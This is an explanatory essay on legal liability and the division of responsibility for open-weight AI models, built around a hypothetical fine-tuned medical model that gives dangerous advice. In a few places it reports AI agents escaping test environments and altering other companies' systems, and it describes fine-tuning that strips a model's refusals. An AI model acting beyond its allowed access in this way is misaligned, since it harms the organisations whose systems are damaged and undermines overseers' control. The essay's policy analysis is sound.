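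Calls for a new proposal have grown since AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during testing. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that several members of the European Parliament saw the incidents as evidence of legal gaps. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, has maintained that the AI Act is enough to address the risks from agents. The Act lets the Commission fine a developer, but the fine would not compensate an organisation whose systems an agent had damaged.

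### The same injury in an American court

If the clinics were in the United States, liability would depend largely on state law. To win a negligence claim, the patient would have to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused her injury. The clinics owe their own patients a duty, and blaming the software is unlikely to help them. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* describes a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a grieving passenger about a discount. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity", but the tribunal held the airline liable.

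The firm published a medical model without checking whether its safeguards still worked. A jury could well find that careless, because the danger was known and a short test would have cost little. If the firm had tested the model, published the bad results and told clinics not to let patients use it unsupervised, the clinics would look much more careless than the firm.

The claim against Heron's developer is harder to make because someone else changed the model. Fine-tuning is hardly misuse, since the developer published the weights partly so that people could do it. But American courts have disagreed about how far a manufacturer must protect people from foreseeable changes to its product. Two New York cases, about factory and kitchen machinery, closely resemble Heron's.

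In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker injured his hand. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for the design, even if it could have foreseen the change, because the machine had been safe when sold. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), someone had removed the guard from a meat grinder. The same court held that a manufacturer might still be liable for failing to warn about the danger of such a change.

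On that reasoning, Heron's developer might not have to build safeguards that survive every modification, but it should warn modifiers that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken them. The case for a warning is even stronger than it was for the grinder, because the firm could damage Heron's refusals without noticing, while anyone can see that a grinder's guard is missing.

In many states, someone who claims a design was defective must also identify a reasonable alternative. The patient would struggle to name a way to make refusals survive fine-tuning, because most published defences fail when other researchers test them. She could argue that the developer should have kept the weights private, but a court might regard a closed model as a different product. A victim of a biological attack might have a better argument, because O'Brien and colleagues filtered dangerous biology out of their training data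 at little cost.

**A deliberate crime** can break the causal link between the developer's conduct and the injury. If a fraudster strips Heron's safeguards and robs someone, he is the obvious defendant, and a court may decide that his crime relieves the developer of liability. It is less likely to do so if the risk of that kind of crime is what made the release careless. A developer whose own tests showed that a modified model could run an attack on a hospital would struggle to argue that such an attack was unforeseeable. European product rules are stricter, because if a product is defective, a third party's actions do not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim.

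**Component suppliers** are generally liable if the component itself was defective, or if they took a substantial part in building it into a product and this made the product defective. A developer that merely uploaded Heron would be liable only if the model itself was defective. If its engineers had helped the clinics set up the service, the patient could also rely on the second ground.

UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* points to *Garcia v. Character.AI* as a sign that courts are starting to treat AI systems as products. A mother sued after her 14-year-old son, who had been using a Character.AI chatbot, killed himself. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let her product claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in the conversations. The judge also let her pursue Google as a component supplier because she alleged that it had helped integrate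 its model into the app. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so a jury never decided whether the allegations were true.

Neither *Garcia* nor the Air Canada case involved a modified open model. Character.AI ran its own service and could see and change it, so the *Garcia* ruling offers little guidance about a developer that has lost track of its weights. The distinction between design and ideas could also cause trouble for the patient, who would say that the clinics' service was badly designed. The clinics might reply that she was really complaining about what it told her.

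An American host would probably rely on Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from many claims over information supplied by other people. It is unsettled whether weights count as information under that law. The protection would be weaker for a host that ran Heron Clinic and generated the answer than for one that only stored the file.

Changing one fact at a time gives these likely results:

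| Change to the case | EU product rules | American tort law |
|---|---|---|
| A university released Heron with no business behind it | The university is exempt | Negligence is still possible; strict product liability is unlikely |
| The firm removed the safeguards on purpose | It is liable without proof of fault either way | Its fault is easier to prove, and the developer has a better defence |
| A nurse approved the answer without reading it | Her mistake does not reduce a manufacturer's liability | The clinics are also liable for her negligence |
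| The patient ignored a pharmacist's warning | A court may reduce or refuse compensation if she was at fault | Most states reduce her award; some may bar it |
| The answer cost her money but did not injure her | No claim | Usually no product or negligence claim, though there are exceptions |

### What the SAFE AI Act would change

The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers of frontier models liable to third parties for the models' unintended actions. Hashim and colleagues describe the draft's liability rules as ambitious.

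That would clearly cover a company whose own agent escaped from a test and damaged someone else's network. It is less clear how it would apply if another person had fine-tuned Heron Max, the developer's larger model. The developer could be liable for harm caused by strangers' changes if the fine-tuned version still counted as its model, but if it did not, a few dollars' worth of fine-tuning could end the developer's liability. "Unintended" is also ambiguous, because when a criminal trains a model to break into networks, the criminal intends the resulting attack but the developer does not.

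The principle that Hashim and colleagues describe therefore leaves open whether developers would be liable for every later fine-tuned version. The answer would depend on the definitions of a model, its developer and an unintended action, which the sponsors can still change before introducing a bill.

Rep. Sara Jacobs, one of the act's sponsors, makes a broader case for it in a statement from her office. She argues that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". The victims of such incidents have no contract with the developer and no say in its precautions. That is a good reason to let them claim compensation, but a weaker reason to make the developer pay for something a modifier did deliberately.

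Other proposals divide the cost differently. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Rep. Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm. Another discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, would require developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

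The *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, covers developers and deployers in separate sections. National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that deployers could be liable for unauthorised modifications or misuse, but could ask the court to dismiss them from the case if the developer was available and solvent. This would help a clinic that used an American company's model, but not one that used a model from a foreign developer that ignored the lawsuit. An open licence also authorises most modifications, so "unauthorised" might exclude much of what people do to open models.

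A model bill for state legislatures, published in July by the Future of Life Institute (2026), would make a developer that released weights strictly liable for five years for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from a derivative or later deployment. Deployers, distributors and universities would be exempt. The bill declares developing and releasing frontier models an "abnormally dangerous activity", a category that courts have traditionally used for work such as blasting. The developer could not defend itself by saying that the model had acted autonomously.

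This would give developers a strong reason to test the most harmful version of their model that someone could make. It would also make them pay for choices they could not control, and some would probably stop publishing weights. A companion bill from the Future of Life Institute counts businesses that fine-tune a model for resale as distributors. If the same definition applied to the strict-liability bill, someone who removed a model's safeguards and sold it would be exempt from strict liability, though victims could still sue for negligence. The bill would not help the patient, because a single overdose does not count as a catastrophe.

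### Proving which model gave the answer

All these claims depend on evidence that may soon disappear. The clinics might have switched to a new version of Heron Clinic by the time the patient finds a lawyer. If their service counts as a high-risk system, the AI Act will eventually require them to keep the logs they control for at least six months, but the patient has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. Provenance tests can link a file to Heron only if somebody has kept the file.

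If the clinics kept the model, the patient's expert can run it again without asking its developer, which would not be possible with a closed model.

The expert could put her question to the original Heron 1,000 times and to Heron Clinic 1,000 times, using the clinics' settings. A simple formula then estimates the chance that the fine-tuning caused the dangerous answer:

*chance = (rate after fine-tuning − rate before) / rate after fine-tuning*

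If the original gives the answer 4 times and Heron Clinic gives it 40 times, the chance is 36/40, or 90%. If the original gives it 30 times, the chance falls to 10/40, or 25%, and the evidence points towards Heron or the clinics' settings. American claimants usually have to show that a cause was more likely than not, so the fine-tuning would need to more than double the rate. The calculation assumes that fine-tuning prevented none of the original's mistakes, which may be wrong for a model trained on medical letters.

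Under the EU directive, the patient would not need this calculation to win against the clinics, because they are liable for the whole service. She would still have to show that the answer led her to take the double dose and that the dose caused her illness. The calculation would matter when the clinics tried to recover money from the firm or the developer.

### Finding someone who can pay

A judgment against two people with no assets is worth very little. The EU directive deals with this through joint and several liability, which lets an injured person collect the whole sum from any liable party. That party can then seek contributions from the others.

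Suppose all three are liable, and a court considers the firm 50% responsible, the clinics 30% and the developer 20%, but the firm has no money. The patient could collect all €400,000 from the clinics. The clinics could then recover €80,000 from the developer, but might bear the remaining €320,000. If each party owed only its own share, the clinics would pay €120,000 and the patient would receive €200,000 in total. American states differ on which approach to use.

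Joint liability protects the patient better, and it gives clinics a reason to find out who made their model before they use it. But it can be harsh on a careful business that is the only one with money. Clinics might respond by avoiding small modifiers, even those whose models are safe.

Insurance would spread the cost. The clinics' insurer could ask for proof of a refusal test before agreeing to cover the service, and charge more if no nurse checked the replies. Heron's developer would be much harder to insure because it can't say how many copies exist or what people do with them. A single flaw could also cause injuries through hundreds of products, leaving the insurer with all the claims at once.

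Insurance also depends on liability. The Institute for Law & AI points out that companies have no reason to buy cover for harm they do not expect to pay for. Making insurance compulsory would not solve this, because premiums would not reflect the risk if gaps in the law or safe harbours kept victims from claiming.

A safe harbour protects a company from some lawsuits if it meets certain conditions. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) contrasts the "stick" of liability with the "carrot" of immunity in return for outside audits and disclosure. Immunity is attractive because a company may be more willing to publish a model's faults if nobody can use them against it in court, and Heron's modifiers need to know about those faults.

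The RISE Act, a 2025 federal bill, offered such an exchange. VentureBeat's *RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* reports that developers would have to publish evaluation methods, limitations and known failures, among other things, and update them within 30 days of a new version or a newly discovered flaw. A developer that missed the deadline or acted recklessly would lose its protection. Doctors and other professionals would remain responsible for how they used AI, and the safe harbour would not cover non-professional use. Heron's developer might have protection if a doctor used the model to draft a reply, but not if the patient questioned it directly.

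The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a safe harbour for open weights. Lower legal risk might persuade more American companies to publish models that could compete with Chinese ones. But OpenAI and Amazon have published weights without this protection, so fear of lawsuits evidently does not stop every company. An American safe harbour would also not protect a company from the EU directive, which bars national laws from limiting a manufacturer's liability to the injured person.

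The conditions for immunity would have to measure something useful. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposed federal framework and found that its severe-risk evaluations and outside audits relied on methods that do not exist yet. A developer could pass a poor audit and gain immunity, leaving the patient worse off than before. A more modest condition would require the developer to publish the results of a test on a fine-tuned copy, which modifiers and deployers could at least use.

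None of these measures would compensate a victim if the only liable party were anonymous or bankrupt. The EU directive allows member states to use existing compensation schemes or create new ones for such cases, preferably without public money. A levy on companies that sell AI services could fund a scheme, but careful companies would then pay for harm done by modifiers whom nobody could find.

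## How should responsibility be divided?

The developer of an open model is the only party that can stop a dangerous release, but it knows the least about how people will use the model afterwards. Some people therefore want developers to bear most of the duties, while others would rather regulate the businesses and individuals who use the models. In July 2026 this became a public argument between AI companies, many of which stood to gain or lose money from the outcome.

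### Developers, because a release is permanent

A single company can take precautions for everyone before it releases a model, whereas after release thousands of modifiers and deployers would each have to take their own, and those who intend harm would not take any.

A recent incident with a closed model shows how much the timing of disclosure matters. During a cybersecurity test, a configuration mistake by the testing company let Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 onto the internet, and the model altered another company's internal systems. According to Tech Policy Press, Meta disclosed this on 5 August, nearly four weeks after releasing the model to the public through an API. Meta could still have changed or withdrawn the model at that point. But it was also planning to publish the weights of a newer version, and a disclosure four weeks after that kind of release would come too late to do either. Özcan,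 in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, warns that without much better governance, each new open model is "another uncontrolled experiment on the public".

Anthropic set out its own version of the developer-first approach on 27 July, in a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He said he had never called for a ban on open models and described those without dangerous capabilities as a public good. His main worry is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models, whether or not they are open. He also worries about cyberattacks and biological attacks, where open weights may be riskier because developers cannot monitor or withdraw them. He thinks barring American businesses from using Chinese models would not help, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

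Amodei would instead keep advanced chips out of China, act against large-scale distillation of American models, and require safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He wants the tests to show whether open models are more dangerous. But his statement does not specify who would run the tests, what result would count as a failure, or what would happen to a model that failed. Nor does it specify whether testers would fine-tune the model first, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

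In Techdirt (2026), Mike Masnick accused Amodei of opposing a ban on open models while asking for measures that would hold them back. He argued that testing catches dangerous capabilities however a model acquired them, so punishing distillation adds nothing to safety and mainly hurts cheaper competitors. He also warned that compulsory testing could become a formality that only the largest companies could afford.

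The point about distillation is only partly right. Amodei wants the crackdown mainly to slow China's progress, which a safety test would not do. Slower progress would also give defenders longer to prepare. But someone who cares about misuse and not about national rivalry has much less reason to support the crackdown.

The point about cost is harder to answer. A thorough evaluation costing $2 million would add 1% to the cost of a model that took $200 million to train, but 40% to the cost of a distilled model that took $5 million. Amodei welcomes proposals to exempt less capable models, which would spare most start-ups and universities. An exemption would not help a small developer whose cheap model turned out to be very capable, but a government could pay for that developer's tests.

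Anthropic had published no open models, so strict rules for them would affect it little. The Next Web also notes a tension with the company's response in June, when the government restricted exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic objected that other companies' models offered the same capability, and defenders of open models make much the same argument against restricting those. Testing every company's models would treat American competitors alike, but Amodei accepts that testing would work only if it were global and China's government took part. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), finds the company's cybersecurity concerns credible but thinks that restricting access may favour large AI companies and will not stop sophisticated attackers.

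An opinion article in the Washington Examiner opposes both requiring federal permission to publish weights and holding developers indefinitely liable for what unknown people later build. Responsibility can fall first on developers without that indefinite liability. Someone who finds it unfair can still support a duty to test a maliciously fine-tuned copy, because that duty ends once the developer has run the test and acted on the result, whereas liability for derivatives could last as long as people use them.

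### Deployers and users, because harm depends on context

In the March 2024 AI Snake Oil essay *AI safety is not a model property*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that developers cannot prevent most misuse by changing the model. Their simplest example is phishing, in which an email tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary deadline reminder, because the danger is in the linked web page, which the model has no access to. A model would have to refuse to write any emails to reliably avoid writing phishing emails.

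Disinformation raises the same problem. Even a model that never wrote anything false could summarise real news stories for someone who then presented them misleadingly. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research finding that true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did.

They would put most defences where attackers use the model's output, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous websites. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* makes a similar case about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It identifies practical expertise, laboratory access, materials and DNA-order screening as the hard limits on misuse, and points out that closed models can provide much of the same text.

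These defences have to keep up with the attackers. If a filter stops 99% of 100,000 phishing emails, 1,000 get through. If cheap models let criminals send ten times as many, the filter has to stop 99.9% to keep the number at 1,000. Email companies and their customers pay for that improvement, not the model's developer. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such defences cost the rest of society a great deal. They think developers, who profit from the good uses, morally ought to bear some of that cost, but they know of no legal tool to make developers do so.

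Cullen O'Keefe replies in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the surrounding system, so blanket statements against either are unhelpful. For example, only the developer can filter out dangerous biology, as O'Brien and colleagues did. Narayanan and Kapoor also make exceptions. They want models to refuse to produce child sexual abuse material, which is harmful in any context. They also agree that it makes sense to study the model when people rely on faulty medical advice, so their main argument doesn't cover the patient who doubled her dose.

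AI agents have weakened the claim that a model lacks the context to recognize misuse. An agent that researches a victim, writes the email, takes over the account and hides the evidence has information about most of the crime, so a well-trained model can recognize it and refuse. But if the model's weights are open, the criminal can remove its refusals first, so email scanners are still needed.

Deployers remain the right people to assess a particular service. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) compares traditional safety engineering, which might test a self-driving car for certain roads and weather, with work on what a frontier model could do in any setting. The clinics can do the first kind of work for their messaging service, but they lack the staff and the training records to find out whether Heron could help someone make a bomb.

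### Matching duties to knowledge and control

Slater's principle that duties should match what each party knows and controls would leave no single party with most of the responsibility. He thinks too many proposals assume that one company develops a product, distributes it and governs what happens next. He gives the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products, as one example of a better fit. The Act largely excludes free software supplied outside commercial activity and creates lighter duties for "open-source software stewards", the organisations that support such projects.

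For Heron, this would mean that the developer tests the original model and discloses its weaknesses, the two-person firm tests what its fine-tuning changed, and the clinics supervise the service. Where several parties could do the same job, cost can determine who does it. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the "least cost avoider" principle, which gives a duty to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. If the developer can find a fault for €50,000, and 200 deployers would each spend €2,000 to find it themselves, leaving the job to the developer saves €350,000.

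The approach works well as long as the person in control has a name and address:

| Cause of the harm | Who controls the model at that point | Can the authorities find them? | Who else could have acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clinic ignores complaints about bad advice | The clinic | Yes | Few others, because only the clinic sees the complaints |
| A registered firm damages the safeguards by accident | The firm | Usually | The developer, by warning it; the clinic, by testing |
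| Someone anonymously publishes a version without refusals | The uploader, until others download it | Seldom | The developer before release; the host while the file is up |
| A fraudster modifies the model at home | The fraudster | Only by investigating the fraud | The developer before release; banks and email companies |

In the last two cases, the principle assigns the duty to the right person but does very little to protect the victim.

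Whether the developer should then answer for the harm depends partly on when we measure its control. Heron's developer cannot control the fraudster, but it had complete control over the model the day before release and could have known how little it takes to remove refusals. If only later control counted, a company could escape duties by publishing its weights. Slater objects to making developers monitor and control what others do with a model, but that objection does not rule out duties before release.

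A developer could fairly object that almost any misuse of a general model is vaguely foreseeable. Fraudsters will use Heron to write emails, just as they use word processors. The duty therefore needs a limit. Developers could be held responsible for omitting precautions that would have made a real difference, such as filtering out dangerous biology, but not for crimes that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. Some harms would still leave no responsible party whom the law could reach. Society accepts this for ordinary computers, but would find it much harder to accept for an epidemic.

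### Hosts and cloud companies

Companies that run models for others have customer accounts and payment details, so they can sometimes identify people nobody else can. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. They expect monitoring to be easier than training a model to refuse, because a single request for an email reveals very little, while an analyst can compare hundreds of requests from one account with a known attack. When they wrote, however, companies disclosed too little to show how well such monitoring worked.

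The duty has to fit the service. A site that only stores files has no requests to monitor. A company that rents out servers may see only who is paying and how much computing power they use, but it could check customers' identities and respond to reports of crime.

Cloud companies are a more useful checkpoint for large models than for small ones, because most people who want to misuse a model the size of Ergo would have to rent servers, while a small model can run on a good home computer.

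Monitoring also threatens privacy, one of the main reasons for choosing an open model. If the clinics use Heron Clinic to keep patients' messages private, they will not want a cloud company reading them. A narrower rule could have the company rely on identity checks, complaints and unusual patterns of use, without routinely reading messages. It would miss some crimes that a full review would catch, and strict rules of either kind could send customers to hosts with looser checks.

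### Could restriction make people less safe?

Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that if governments restrict open models without offering a supervised alternative, people may turn to informal copies, foreign cloud services or providers that Western regulators cannot reach. Harm could then become harder to detect without becoming much less common.

Whether this makes matters worse depends on how many people the restriction stops and how many of the rest disappear from view. Suppose 100 people are misusing open models, half of them on services where someone might notice. A restriction stops 40 of them, but only 10% of the remaining 60 stay on such services. The number of unseen misusers rises from 50 to 54, even though misuse has fallen overall. If the restriction had stopped 60 people instead, and 10% of the rest had stayed on such services, the unseen number would have dropped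 to 36.

Nobody has measured these quantities for open models. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Both examples show that people evade rules, but smuggling chips is different from downloading weights, and neither example shows that restrictions increased harm. Gomes accepts that limits on access can reduce real risks, especially when a model has extreme capabilities.

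The argument about poorer countries is more persuasive. Gomes cites research from 2024 that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the graphics processors that AI needs. The United States and China together had 49 regions with such processors, compared with 52 in the rest of the world. For a health ministry in a country without such a region, a small open model on its own servers may be the only alternative to sending patients' data abroad.

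Gomes would leave weights open and put controls in the chips that run them. The hardware would produce signed records of training runs above a certain size and report regularly to an oversight body. The most capable models would run only on approved installations. Several governments would have to agree before anyone could switch off a chip, because a single government might use that power to censor or punish its opponents.

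This is hard to reconcile with Gomes's own account of the danger. Removing safeguards takes very little computing, so recording only large training runs would miss it, and a threshold low enough to catch it would also catch much ordinary work. Tying the most capable models to approved installations would stop people from copying them freely, which is much of what makes a model open. Chips already in use would also keep running for years with few or no controls.

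### The industry letter

American companies made their own case against restriction in an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), published on 24 July with 25 signatories. Tom's Hardware notes that the letter came four days after reports that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models. Microsoft (2026), which publishes the list, counted more than 270 signatories by 3 August.

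The signatories acknowledge that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They want the government to widen access to computing, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". They defend distillation as a common and legitimate technique but accept action against unlawful copying.

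| Company | Position on the letter | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Organised it | Sells more chips if thousands of companies run their own models |
| Microsoft | Among the first to sign | Hosts open models and sells access to closed ones |
| Hugging Face | Among the first to sign | Hosts open models |
| Meta and Mistral | Among the first to sign | Publish open models |
| OpenAI and Google | Joined within days | Sell mostly closed models but also publish open ones |
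| Anthropic | Did not sign | Sells closed models |

The State of AI makes the point about Nvidia and Microsoft, and adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would all benefit from restrictions on foreign open models. OpenAI and Google therefore signed a letter partly against their own interests, perhaps out of embarrassment, and Masnick thinks the attention to their absence changed their minds. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics of the closed companies, including the Trump adviser David Sacks, have warned of regulatory capture, where safety rules end up protecting the largest companies. These interests are a reason to check each side's evidence, but they do not make either side wrong.

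Amodei agrees with the signatories about competition and customers' control but disputes that wide access necessarily favours defenders. He fears that a capable model could quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. The signatories' argument is more convincing for software, where a developer can send out a fix in days, though many users are slow to install it.

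The letter also leaves open who should be responsible for a harmful derivative. Its signatories favour protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That approach suits a product that a company can correct after the first accident, but the first demonstrated harm from an open model may come when thousands of people already have the weights.

### Rewarding safer open models

The leading AI companies want Congress to protect them from antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, so that they can work together against security threats and the theft and distillation of their models. In October, the Manhattan Institute proposed granting this protection on the condition that companies using it publish capable open models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. The protection would not cover claims from injured patients.

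A release schedule would let evaluators examine a model before release and give businesses American models they could plan around. The think tank partly blames irregular American releases for the popularity of Chinese models. But a useful schedule could be hard to set. A company that published after three months would be giving away a model it was still trying to sell, but open models trail closed ones by so little that few people would need the model after a year. A promised date could also put pressure on the evaluators.

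The antitrust protection may not be worth much to the companies, either. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that they already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, take the legal uncertainty more seriously and discuss a bill to stop it from deterring legitimate cooperation. If Miller is right, companies have little reason to trade their models for protection, and they would have no reason to do so if Congress gave them the protection without conditions.

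Others would not offer the exemption at all. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request a ruse. Law360 reports that the companies sought a broad exemption to coordinate a slowdown in development, and that the Trump administration described the request as "moat-digging". The Manhattan Institute could answer that its condition would create competition by making capable models available to everyone. That answer depends on Congress keeping the exemption narrow and someone enforcing the schedule.

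Hedlin would instead have the US government promise to pay developers whose open models meet performance and safety criteria it sets, with total funding in the tens of billions of dollars. The government would pay only on delivery and take no shares in the companies. Agencies that benefit from running their own models would also favour secure American open models when buying AI. Closed developers could sell the right to distil their models. This would give developers of open models a lawful way to learn from closed ones, which could ease part of the dispute over distillation.

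Payment on delivery gives a developer a reason to make safeguards last, provided the criteria include tests on fine-tuned copies. Neither plan would bind Moonshot or Z.ai, although Hedlin thinks strong American open models would make it easier for the United States to agree on common standards with China.

### Where the views part

Amodei and the letter's signatories both oppose a general ban and accept that developers lose control of published weights. Much of the remaining disagreement is about facts.

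One disagreement is about how much risk a release adds. The Wilson Center expects the shortage of laboratory skills and materials to keep holding attackers back, while Amodei thinks a sufficiently capable model could overcome much of that obstacle. If a model mostly repeats what people can already find, screening DNA orders is a better use of effort than restricting weights. If it can guide a novice through the practical work, releasing it becomes dangerous. Written tests of biological knowledge can't settle the dispute because they don't show what someone could do in a laboratory.

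People also disagree about whether safeguards can last. If developers can leave out dangerous knowledge without spoiling the rest of the model, a duty on them could be fairly easy to meet and compatible with open release. Amodei mentions research on training models in separable modules as one promising method. If no safeguard survives modification, testing the modified version leaves the developer of a dangerous model to choose between publishing the model and keeping it private. A strict testing rule would then work much like a ban on the most dangerous open models, even if its supporters opposed a ban on open models in general.

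The case for regulating people downstream depends on whether anyone can find them. Regulators can inspect the clinics and fine the recruiter, but they may never learn who removed Heron's refusals. Duties on cloud companies will help catch fewer attackers as smaller models improve.
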